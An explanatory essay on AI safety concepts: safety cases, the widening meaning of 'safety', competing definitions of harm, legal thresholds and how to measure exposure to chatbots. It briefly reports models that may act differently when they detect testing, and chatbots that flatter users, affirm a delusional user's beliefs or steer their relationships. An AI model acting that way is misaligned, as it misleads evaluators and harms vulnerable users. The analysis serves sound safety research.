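Standards bodies have begun with systems like the sign reader. In 2024 ISO and IEC published a technical report on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469, and ISO published a specification on AI safety in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment, such as the light beam on a press, working correctly. Neither document is a full international standard. Technical reports provide information rather than requirements, and ISO uses specifications like PAS 8800 to publish guidance before a full standard is ready.

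According to the IET's guidance, conventional standards recommend particular ways of writing and checking software, but developers build AI by very different methods. They therefore can't show that they followed the usual good practice, and have to justify the system with another argument. For the sign reader, that argument might include evidence that the training photographs cover the weather and roads where the car will drive. The IET groups its guidance under ten "pillars", including data, security, human factors and maintenance. It also says there are no generally agreed norms for good safety practice in AI, and that following its guidance may not be enough to comply with the law.

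This approach is less useful for a general chatbot, because it starts with a particular safety function, such as stopping the press. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, have instead borrowed the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reviewed this work in March 2026 and concluded that it differs greatly from established practice. Many frontier safety cases focus on the decision to release a finished model rather than its whole development, and argue from tests that the model has no dangerous capabilities. Feakins and colleagues also dispute a suggestion that a developer's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable systems. They argue that a careful organisation matters more when a system is opaque and powerful.

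They illustrate their alternative with a model that could help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The developer first traces the hazard to the training data, which is too large to clean completely. It then uses people's ratings of the model's answers to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because that method is imperfect, the developer adds training in which the model reasons about safety rules before it answers. Finally, someone has to accept the remaining risk, including the risk that training on people's ratings makes the model more inclined to flatter its users.

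These steps follow ISO/IEC's procedure and make the developer's decisions easier to examine. But most of the evidence will still come from tests of the model's behaviour. A safety case cannot ensure that those tests measure what their names suggest, or that a model behaves the same way when it detects that it is being tested.

Extreme harms cause a further problem. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinity, so a one-in-a-billion risk would equal a one-in-ten risk. They suggest that the British rule of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable eases this problem. But no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite risk, so the rule would require a company to take every measure that lowered the probability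 at all, including never releasing the model. The company would have to put a finite value on the catastrophe before it could use the rule.

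## What counts as harm when nobody is physically hurt?

Many AI safety researchers count it as harm when a hiring program rejects a qualified woman because of her sex, or when a chatbot leaves a lonely user more anxious, even though neither causes physical injury. There is less agreement about these cases than about catastrophes, which are clearly harmful even though a company may struggle to put a value on them.

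*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes how the word "safety" came to cover such cases. The term "concept creep" comes from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it in 2016 for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. A concept can spread horizontally, to new kinds of things, or vertically, to milder cases. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by a more powerful child against a weaker one. It has since spread horizontally to adults at work and people online, and vertically to acts that are unintended or happen only once.

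### Wider and milder

Fearnley and Habli measure the change against a definition from safety science that is close to ISO/IEC's and also covers harm to human health, property and the environment. They chose it because AI safety researchers already borrow methods from safety science, industrial standards rely on it, and its meaning is fairly settled. Harm to health here includes severe psychological injury, such as trauma, as well as death, broken bones and burns.

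They find that "safety" has spread horizontally to systemic injustice, meaning harm to whole communities or institutions, such as discrimination or the erosion of democracy. The British government's discussion paper for its 2023 AI Safety Summit listed bias and disruption to labour markets among the societal harms. That year the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, asked for an "expansive" definition that would cover accidents, misuse, structural harms to society, and harms further up the supply chain, such as poor working conditions. The other horizontal addition is existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation.

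The vertical spread extends harm to milder psychological effects, such as low mood, isolation and dependence on a chatbot. Researchers have proposed safety benchmarks for users' emotional well-being. *EmoAgent*, a 2025 study by Qiu and colleagues, tested character-based chatbots on patients simulated by a language model. Fearnley and Habli cite it as finding a worse mental state in over 34.4% of participants who regularly talked to these chatbots, but because the participants were simulated, the figure cannot show how many people the chatbots harm.

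They also cite the EU's AI Act for a ban on manipulation that causes "physical or psychological harm". That wording comes from the European Commission's 2021 proposal. The Act adopted in 2024 uses "significant harm" instead, and its preamble includes damage to financial interests. The final text therefore covers more kinds of harm, but only when they are significant.

### How far has the concept moved?

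The baseline definition of harm is broader than Fearnley and Habli's account suggests. They write that safety assessments have traditionally given priority to direct, immediate and often physical harms, but ISO/IEC note in the 2014 Guide that safety can also concern long-term health consequences. Hearing loss after twenty years beside a noisy press, for example, is damage to health even though it is not immediate. The baseline also included severe psychological injury, so it already covers psychosis caused by a chatbot.

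Safety already covered severe psychological harm, but its coverage of milder harm may be new. Habli wrote in 2024 that system safety had "more recently" included damage to psychological well-being. A year later, Fearnley and Habli treated the inclusion of well-being as an extension brought about by AI. If the 2024 statement is right, part of the spread to milder harms took place within safety engineering itself.

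Fearnley and Habli suggest that concern for vulnerable users has also lowered the threshold for harm. ISO/IEC already tell drafters to consider consumers who face greater risk because of their age, literacy, or physical or mental condition. A flashing light that annoys most people can give someone with epilepsy a seizure, which is a serious harm by any standard, so taking account of that person doesn't lower the threshold. The same is true of a chatbot conversation that is harmless to most users but dangerous to someone with a psychotic illness.

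Existential risk also departs less from the old definition of harm than it seems to, because extinction would kill everyone and engineers have always counted deaths. The proposed hazard, an AI system beyond human control, is new, and so is the lack of evidence about its probability. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency, which does go beyond the old definition because people could suffer it while remaining alive and healthy.

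Systemic injustice is the clearest case of horizontal spread, though some of its effects fit existing categories of harm. The American healthcare model that underestimated Black patients' needs, for example, could damage their health, which engineers already count as harm. But a program that unfairly refuses someone a loan needs a new category, because it injures nobody and damages nothing the applicant owns.

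### Is the wider meaning useful?

Fearnley and Habli see benefits in the expansion, though they do not say whether it is good or bad overall. They expect people managing risk to look beyond technical faults to how a system affects its users and society. They also expect better safety cases, because developers will have to specify which harms they considered, why these matter, and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable.

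One drawback of a broad definition of safety is that people dispute what the field is for. John Tasioulas, an Oxford philosopher, complained that the declaration from the 2023 summit had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking the American agency that prevents workplace injuries to deal with discrimination and layoffs as well. Other researchers object to including existential risk, partly because they do not want to be associated with the philosophical movements behind it.

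A vague concept can also help companies mislead people. Fearnley and Habli mention "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a general improvement in a model's abilities as an improvement in safety.

Calling every harm a safety matter may not improve safety cases, because the benefit comes from naming each harm, which developers could do without that label. A hospital can assess a chatbot for dangerous advice, discrimination and loss of privacy in three separate documents. The argument for broader risk management is stronger, since harms that no specialist considers their job are easy to miss.

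### Worse off than what?

A longer list of harms does not explain why each one is a harm. A crushed hand needs no explanation because everyone compares it with the hand before the accident. It is less clear what comparison to make when an applicant does not get a job.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes the counterfactual comparative account as the most widely accepted definition of harm. It holds that an action harms a person if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. A press crushing a hand clearly qualifies, but philosophers have found cases that are difficult for the account.

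One objection involves pre-emption, where one cause produces an effect before another can. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so the heart attack left him no worse off. Under the account, the heart attack therefore did not harm him, which seems wrong.

The account also counts some failures to help as harm. In one example, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so under the account Batman has harmed him, though most people would say Batman only failed to do him a favour.

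The philosopher Ben Bradley, who devised the cannonball example, concluded that harm was a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with more coherent concepts. Richens and colleagues instead try to repair the account. They measure harm against a default action, which the person assessing the harm must choose. If the default is for Batman to keep his own golf clubs, he does not harm Robin by keeping them. If Robin had already paid for the clubs in a shop, the default would be to hand them over, and a clerk who kept them would harm him.

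### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues use a medical example to show why it matters what would have happened otherwise. A disease kills half of the people who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. The survival rates are the same:

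*Treatment 1: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8*

*Treatment 2: 0.8*

The treatments differ in whether they kill anyone who would have lived without them. Treatment 1 never does. Treatment 2 kills patients who are allergic to it but would have recovered from the disease. Richens and colleagues assume that the allergy is independent of the ability to recover, so:

*harm of Treatment 2 = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1*

Out of every 100 patients, the results are:

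| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would live with or without treatment | 50 | 40 |
| Live only because of the treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Would die with or without treatment | 20 | 10 |
| Die only because of the treatment | 0 | 10 |

Both treatments raise the number of survivors from 50 to 80, but Treatment 2 does so by saving 40 people and killing 10. An AI system that cares only about survival would be indifferent between them. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for harm:

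*score = survival rate − λ × harm*

The number λ (lambda) expresses how averse the system is to causing harm. If λ is 1, Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.7, so the system chooses Treatment 1, as Richens and colleagues say doctors would.

Researchers cannot get this result from survival statistics alone, because they cannot observe the same patient both treated and untreated. If the allergy affected only people who would have died of the disease anyway, Treatment 2 would do no harm, but if it affected only people who would have recovered, the treatment would kill 20 of them. A trial would find 80% survival in both cases, so researchers also need to know how the treatment works.

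Researchers also disagree about whether the difference should affect the choice of treatment. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) defends an "interventionist" definition, under which a treatment is harmful only if its average result is worse than that of the existing treatment. By that definition the two treatments are equal, because before treatment a patient has an 80% chance of survival with either one. This seems right for a patient who cares only about surviving, but the counterfactual definition is more useful to a family asking whether a doctor's decision killed someone, because it considers whether that patient would have lived with the other treatment.

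### Going round in circles

Sawant and Stensrud also show that counting the people who are worse off can produce contradictory rankings. They invent an example in which a doctor chooses between three options for latent tuberculosis, and they rank six possible outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects).

| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | one-sixth die (1), five-sixths still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
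| Strong antibiotics | half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2), half recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | five-sixths develop tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics (3), one-sixth recover without side effects (6) |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But between two-thirds and five-sixths would do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever at least as many patients gain as lose would therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which are worse for most patients than no treatment. Comparing average outcomes avoids this cycle, because all three options average 3.5 when the ranks are used as scores.

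This is a good objection to counting winners and losers, but it is weaker against Richens and colleagues' measure, which also counts how much each person loses. With one fixed default, the measure gives each option a single score, so the ranking cannot be circular. Choosing a different default can still change the ranking.

### The causal account

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of well-being instead of a default action. They say that an action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

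- The person ends up below the default level.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

A test for causation can hold other facts as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he had already died of a heart attack. If we remove the heart attack but keep fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

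The default level determines when a failure to help counts as harm. Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so going without them does not put him below the default. A waiter who gets no tip is below the default in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Whether failing to tip is harmful therefore depends on the country, which Beckers and colleagues consider an advantage of their definition.

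Their main example is a driverless car that will hit a stationary car in eight seconds. Its procedure for handing control to the driver, Bob, allows him ten seconds, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures him. Hitting the other car would have injured him much worse. If the default is that Bob is unhurt, the car harmed him, but it did not "strictly" harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob replies that he could have swerved to safety if the car had alerted him. If he is right and alerting him counts as an option, the car did strictly harm him. The definition cannot settle the argument, but it shows that the two sides disagree about which options the car had.

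Richens and colleagues object that this definition finds harm where there is none. In their example, a soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier is shot. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded. The officer's inaction therefore caused the death and counts as harm, even though the soldier would have died whatever the officer did.

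Beckers and colleagues raise another objection. In their example, a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes the standard drug, and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If the default action is the standard treatment, comparing the treatment with itself shows no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default in this case should be no treatment.

Both sides can explain most of the examples by choosing suitable defaults, but neither has a general rule for choosing them. Even the treatment example depends on this choice. Of the 20 patients in 100 who die under Treatment 1, 16 would have lived under Treatment 2, and the same is true with the treatments swapped. If the default is the best available alternative, the two treatments are equally harmful.

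### Three digital cases

The same questions arise when the alleged harm comes from software. Suppose 500 qualified women apply for jobs, and a biased hiring filter passes 10% of them but 20% of equally qualified men. At the men's rate, 100 of the women would have passed instead of 50. So 50 women lost an interview because of the bias, and the loss can be measured in interviews, jobs or wages.

The victims are hard to identify, though. The filter rejected 450 women, and each has only a one-in-nine chance of being among the 50 it harmed. The baseline is also open to dispute. If the employer previously used a recruiter who would have passed only 30 women, the filter helped 20 women compared with the old practice, but still harmed 50 compared with a fair filter.

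The causal account handles one version of this case better. Suppose a biased manager would have rejected the same women at the next stage. Under the simple counterfactual account, the filter did not harm them, because they would not have got the jobs anyway. The causal account counts the filter's rejection as harm if fair consideration is the default. This is the same problem as the cannonball case, and few people would accept the manager's bias as an excuse for the filter's bias.

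A man who believes his neighbours are spying on him might talk for weeks to a chatbot that agrees and suggests more evidence, until he stops sleeping and needs hospital treatment. The victim is known, and doctors can measure the harm by his symptoms and days in hospital. The baseline is harder to establish, because his illness might have got worse anyway, or he might have found an online forum that encouraged the same belief. Lawsuits over chatbots also raise the question of whether the harm would have happened without the chatbot.

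The comparison also depends on what the chatbot could have done instead. It may have left him worse off than no chatbot would have, and it may also have failed to help him in the way that one urging him to see a doctor could have. The causal account makes the default easier to state, because it can be his health before the conversations, and what might have happened on the forum he never visited no longer excuses the chatbot. But someone still has to show that the chatbot, and not just the illness, caused the decline.

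The hardest case is a small loss spread over a population. For example, fake news reports written by AI might reduce the trust of 50 million people in genuine news by a thousandth of the full scale. None of them would notice, so there would be no identifiable victim. The loss would have to be measured against the level of trust in a world without these reports, which nobody can observe, and trust also rises and falls for other reasons. Surveys can measure trust, but not how bad it is to lose a little of it. Some people may even be better off with less trust, if they previously believed everything they read.

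Adding up the losses gives 50,000 units, the same total as if 50,000 people had lost all their trust and everyone else none, though the two situations are very different. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) warn in *Quantifying Harm* that summing each person's expected harm can give counterintuitive or inappropriate answers. The causal account does not remove the difficulty, because the result depends on which default is used. If the default is the earlier level of trust, 50 million people were harmed, but perhaps nobody was if the default is enough trust to follow an election.

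Both accounts define harm by its effect on an individual, which is probably the wrong way to measure it here. An election can go badly because millions of voters doubt accurate reports, even if none of them is noticeably worse off because of their own doubt. A better test is whether the news still keeps the public informed.

### Sorting the harms

Researchers who record AI incidents need categories even without an agreed theory of harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, sorts harms into three layers by where they first arose. "Capability" covers harm from a system's own outputs, such as an error or a biased result. "Human interaction" covers harm from the way people use or encounter a system, such as manipulation or over-reliance. "Systemic" covers harm to broader systems such as markets, institutions and the environment, including any harm that exists only in aggregate.

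The biased filter belongs in the first layer (capability), the chatbot most likely in the second, and the loss of trust in the third. Assigning each incident to only one layer loses some information. If thousands of employers used the same filter, it could shut women out of a whole occupation, but the incident would still count under capability because the harm first arose there.

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) divides harm much more finely, into 66 types covering more than 1,500 incidents. The paper also tests its taxonomy on harms from 16 works of science fiction. It defines ethical harm as any adverse effect or damage to individuals, groups, systems or environments, which would include even the payroll program that skips every 256th employee. A definition this broad is useful for keeping records, but not for deciding which harms matter most.

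*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) contrasts taxonomies of harm with taxonomies that sort incidents by cause. One scheme from the MIT AI Risk Repository, for example, classifies incidents by whether a human or an AI caused the problem, whether it was intentional, and when it happened. The biased filter might go under "AI, unintentional, after deployment", with no mention of discrimination. Both kinds of description are useful, but a regulator can't easily combine records that list only the harm with records that list only the cause.

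### Where official texts draw the line

Legislators have to be more definite, because a legal definition determines who must do what. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 regulates online services, and the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published its definitions in 2024 to help governments keep comparable records. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most capable models.

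| Text | Term | What counts | Minimum size |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | harm | physical or psychological harm | none in the definition |
| EU AI Act | serious incident | death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights | one death or one case of serious harm to health is enough |
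| OECD | AI incident | harm to health, property, communities or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of human rights or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | none |
| OECD | AI hazard | an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident | none |
| California SB 53 | catastrophic risk | death or serious injury; damage to or loss of property | more than 50 people or more than $1 billion, in a single incident |
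| New York RAISE Act, as amended | catastrophic risk | same as California | same as California |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gave New York's threshold as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final version of the act changed that threshold. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. New York and California now define catastrophic risk in the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

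The OECD uses "hazard" to mean an event or a set of circumstances, which is closer to a near miss or a hazardous situation than to the engineering sense of the word. In engineering, the gap where a press closes is a hazard even when the press is idle.

The definitions also treat the three digital cases differently. The biased filter could count as a serious incident in the EU if it breached a duty not to discriminate, and as an AI incident under the OECD's definition, but it would fall far short of the American threshold. The chatbot case could qualify as harm to health under the EU and OECD definitions. It also fits the British definition of harm, although the Online Safety Act applies only to certain kinds of service. The slight loss of trust doesn't clearly fit any of the definitions, except perhaps the OECD's "harm to communities".

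California's definition picks out disasters that developers of powerful models must plan for, and other laws deal with smaller harms, including incidents that kill 40 people. But the words "single incident" make it unclear whether the definition covers harms that occur one user at a time. Suppose the same fault in a chatbot contributes to 60 deaths in 60 separate conversations. Those deaths exceed the threshold of 50 only if they count as one incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* lists it as an unsettled question whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

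## What does exposure mean when the hazard is on a screen?

Sixty deaths linked to a chatbot would be far more alarming if 60,000 people used it than if 600 million did. A count of incidents should therefore come with a measure of exposure. But people who write about digital safety use "exposure" in at least three senses, and often don't distinguish between them.

In engineering, people are exposed to a hazard when it can reach them, such as while a press operator's hands are in the die. Moving away or installing a guard ends the exposure.

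Online safety is a field that tries to protect people, especially children, from harm on the internet. In this field, exposure means contact with content, people or conduct. A child who watches a violent video counts as exposed to it. Distance doesn't protect the child, because the video can reach any phone, and the child may keep thinking about it after putting the phone away.

For widely used AI, exposure can also mean dependence, measured by how many people and decisions rely on one system. The Decoder's *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health* reports that 40 million Americans use ChatGPT for medical questions every day. Patients whose doctors consult a chatbot also depend on it, even if they never use it themselves.

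### Meeting a risk without being harmed

NetFamilyNews quotes researchers who complained that over a decade of surveys had asked children whether they saw something inappropriate online, but seldom whether it harmed them. The EU Kids Online network, a group of European researchers, asked about both. *Risks and safety on the internet* (Livingstone, Haddon and colleagues, 2011) reports the network's 2010 survey of 25,142 internet users aged 9 to 16, and one parent of each, in 25 countries. Interviewers visited the children at home and let them answer sensitive questions privately. Asking the children themselves was important because 40% of the parents whose child had seen sexual images online said the child had not.

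The network sorts risks by the child's role. Content risks come from material the child receives, such as pornography. Contact risks come from interactions an adult starts, such as grooming. Conduct risks come from what children do to each other, such as bullying.

Of the children surveyed, 41% had met at least one of the risks on the list, but only 12% said that something on the internet had bothered them. "Bothered" meant that it made them feel uncomfortable or upset, or feel that they shouldn't have seen it. The 12% figure may overstate harm in the engineering sense, because being bothered is a much lower bar than injury or damage to health. It may also miss some harm, because a child may not recognise grooming or notice a slow effect on mood.

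The chance of being upset also varied with the type of risk and the child's age. Out of every 1,000 children, 140 had seen sexual images online and about 23 found them fairly or very upsetting. Only 60 had received nasty or hurtful messages, but more than 30 found them fairly or very upsetting. Children aged 9 and 10 were the least likely to meet an online contact in person, but the meeting bothered 31% of those who did, compared with about 11% across all ages.

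A rule that counts exposure as harm can therefore reward measures that prevent less harm. Suppose a regulator scores platforms by how many children encounter a risk. For every 1,000 children, halving the number who see sexual images prevents 70 exposures and spares about 12 children from being upset. Halving the number who receive nasty messages prevents only 30 exposures but spares at least 15 children from being upset. The regulator would still give the first measure the better score.

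Counting exposure is still useful. Engineers put guards on presses before anyone's hand is crushed, and a child's contact with an adult who wants to abuse them is dangerous enough that a rule should try to prevent all of it. But a regulator comparing different kinds of contact needs to weight each by the probability and severity of harm, the two factors in ISO/IEC's definition of risk.

Rules that reduce exposure also have drawbacks. Livingstone and colleagues compare internet use with cycling. A ban on cycling would prevent accidents, but it would also deprive children of something they value and a chance to learn to handle risk. The same argument now arises over age limits for social media. EU Kids Online's *European children's use, views and worries on age bans on social media* draws on answers from 29,169 children in 19 countries. Lisbon Council's *Children's views on restrictions on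 social media*, which charts these data, shows that 33% thought restrictions would make them feel safer, while 45% thought restrictions would limit their freedom and rights. These opinions cannot show whether a ban would make children safer.

Online risks to children are still a concern even though they do not always lead to harm. *EU Kids Online 2020 finds more risk to children online* (2020), a post from the London School of Economics, reported more risk but not always more harm. In the newest survey, by EU Kids Online (2026), which covers 28,465 children aged 10 to 16, 40% had come across violent or bloody pictures, 39% had seen material on how to become extremely thin, and 37% had seen material about self-harm. In the past month, 23% had been bothered or upset by something online, up from 7% in 2020.

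### OpenAI's weekly figures

A small percentage of a chatbot's users can be a very large number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of the users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another 0.15%, with some overlap, had conversations that included explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Storyboard18's *Over a million ChatGPT users discuss suicide weekly, says OpenAI* (2025) put the number of weekly users at over 800 million, which gives:

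*0.0007 × 800 million = 560,000 people a week*

*0.0015 × 800 million = 1.2 million people a week*

These figures describe signs in what users write, not how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many of these users would have been ill or suicidal even if they had never opened ChatGPT. Some may be better off for the conversation, for instance if it leads them to call a crisis line. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) notes that seeing a therapist is often too expensive or takes too long. People may therefore turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress, which makes cause and effect hard to separate.

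Some of the flagged users may not be in distress. OpenAI says that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases, and compares this to testing for a rare disease. Suppose, with invented figures, that 160,000 of the 800 million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else would flag 144,000 real cases and about 400,000 false ones. The total would be about 0.07% of users, as in OpenAI's estimate, but only about a quarter of those flagged would be real cases. OpenAI's announcement gives no error rate for the actual detector.

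A count of harm would need two more numbers:

*people harmed = people in distress × chance of a bad reply × chance that the reply causes harm*

OpenAI estimated only the first number on the right. It said that its latest update had cut undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but did not publish the rate before or after. In a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of this kind, the new model scored 91%. The remaining 9% can't be used to estimate how many bad replies the 1.2 million people receive each week, because OpenAI chose the test cases for their difficulty and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. It is also uncertain which replies count as bad, since the clinicians who rated them agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. The chance that a bad reply causes harm appears to be unknown.

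ChatGPT now has more than 900 million weekly users, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. If the 2025 percentages still held, 630,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.35 million would show signs of suicidal planning. But OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially, and it does not appear to have updated them.

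OpenAI has since published a different measure of exposure in its first study of teenage use, released on 7 October 2026. Teenagers used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. Fewer than 2% chatted for more than three hours without a break. If long conversations are the main hazard, those few matter much more than the average. Digital Trends cites a Wall Street Journal report that linked at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting to extended ChatGPT conversations, but cautions that such links do not establish that the chatbot was the cause.

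### Choosing a denominator

OpenAI also estimated that 0.01% of messages, or one in 10,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, compared with about one in 1,400 weekly users. The rate per message can be lower because people who show these signs also write many ordinary messages.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality. This figure can't be used to compare Claude with OpenAI's chatbot, even though it is close to OpenAI's 0.07%. OpenAI's figure is a share of users and describes their apparent state of mind, while Anthropic's is a share of conversations and describes what the conversation might do to the user. Sharma and colleagues measured potential because they usually could not observe what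 users went on to believe or do.

Transport has more settled units of exposure than AI does. Road safety researchers divide crashes by miles driven, and *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) reports that aviation deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970. Researchers could measure exposure to AI in prompts, conversations or tasks completed by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), but none of these units is standard.

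The choice can reverse a trend, as in this invented example:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 300 |
| Users | 10 million | 20 million |
| Conversations | 1 billion | 6 billion |
| Incidents per million users | 10 | 15 |
| Incidents per million conversations | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The developer and a critic can both truthfully say that the risk per conversation has halved and that the average user's risk has risen by half, because each user now has three times as many conversations. A hospital that treats the victims will notice that the total number of incidents has tripled. As *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out, the choice of denominator determines which question is being answered.

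Some units of exposure are also easy to inflate. If an agent splits the same job into ten times as many steps, its incident rate per step falls by 90% even though the job is no safer. Counts of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, already have a similar problem. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note that models which reason at length before answering can use orders of magnitude more tokens for marginal gains in performance.

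Trout and colleagues, who include insurers, tried to get around the problem by combining several measures. Their incident index draws on a public database, lawsuits and two AI companies' reports, and their usage index combines user numbers, messages, tokens and spending. From 2023 to 2025, the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index rose 19-fold, so incidents per unit of usage fell to about 20% of the 2023 level. Leaving ChatGPT's weekly users out of the usage index changes that figure to 11%, and leaving out the monthly users of Google's Gemini instead changes it to 25%.

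The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 alternative versions that Trout and colleagues tried, so the decline does not depend on one choice of data. But a drop in the share of incidents that become public would also lower the ratio. If that share had fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level, the true rate would not have improved at all. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting is growing, and they describe the index as a very noisy signal.

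*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on media reports, against better data on driverless cars, the collision reports that California requires from companies testing them. From 2019 to early 2025, the database recorded up to four incidents a month and California up to 22, and the two series hardly moved together (a correlation of 0.12, where 1 would be perfect). Between late 2020 and late 2024, the number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat. Incidents per mile driven appeared to decline, but the decline was not statistically significant.

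No authority collects anything like mileage for deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). Abraham and colleagues instead used the number of "stars" that users of the website GitHub had given to eight software projects, halving each star's weight every two years. Stars show how popular a tool is with programmers, not how many fakes people make with it or how many people see or appear in them.

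The numerator is also unsettled, because definitions of an AI incident differ. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) quotes two. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near harms, while another collection, AIAAIC, requires a sudden event that becomes public. A near miss that a hospital does not disclose would meet only the first definition, and a slow loss of trust in the news probably would not meet the second.

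Companies could supply much better figures, because they know how many people use their products and for how long. Lin and colleagues point out that the operator often has the most complete data on exposure but also has an interest in the result. They want operators who run their own studies to explain their definitions and methods and to allow independent replication where possible.

### When everyone depends on the same model

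An error rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed. Suppose a hiring filter wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in five, and a qualified woman applies to ten employers. If each employer uses a different filter and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same filter and it gives her the same result each time, the chance is one in five. The average error rate per application is one in five in both cases.

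Correlated exposure of this kind is common because so many products use the same few models. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments of the large models that other companies build products on. The largest of the three must therefore supply more than a quarter of deployments, and a fault in its models could affect all of those deployments at once. Someone who checks one app's answer in another may unknowingly be asking the same model twice, and the second answer could repeat the first one's error.

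Insurers are especially vulnerable to this. They can cover 1,000 houses in different towns because the houses are unlikely to burn down together. But if 1,000 policyholders use the same model, one fault could bring 1,000 claims in a week. Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by the failure of a company that supplies the underlying model.

Dependence on one model also has an advantage, since its developer can correct a fault for everyone at once. The maker of a dangerous press has to trace each machine and persuade its owner to have it repaired. OpenAI could retire GPT-4o, the model involved in several of the reported deaths, for all its users. According to Digital Trends, the company claims that the replacement, GPT-5, reduced excessive agreement with users by more than two-thirds. But an update can spread a new fault just as quickly, which is a reason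 to release updates to a small share of users first.

### Exposure without consent or knowledge

Many of the people exposed to an AI system never use it. If 20 loan officers use a program to score 500,000 applicants a year, a developer who measures exposure by the number of accounts would miss nearly everyone the scores affect.

Ordinary chatbots also affect people who don't use them. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude called people in users' lives "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the users what to do about those relationships. A man whose wife leaves him after such a conversation may have no Claude account and may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

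ISO/IEC tell engineers to consider everyone a product affects, so the usual method covers these people. But they are harder to protect, because the probability of harm depends partly on whether people can avoid or limit it. A pedestrian can see a driverless car and step back, but an applicant who doesn't know about a hiring filter can't point out its mistake. Warnings and instructions don't reach the applicant either. Protection therefore has to come from changes to the filter and safeguards around it, such as a person who reviews a sample of the rejections.

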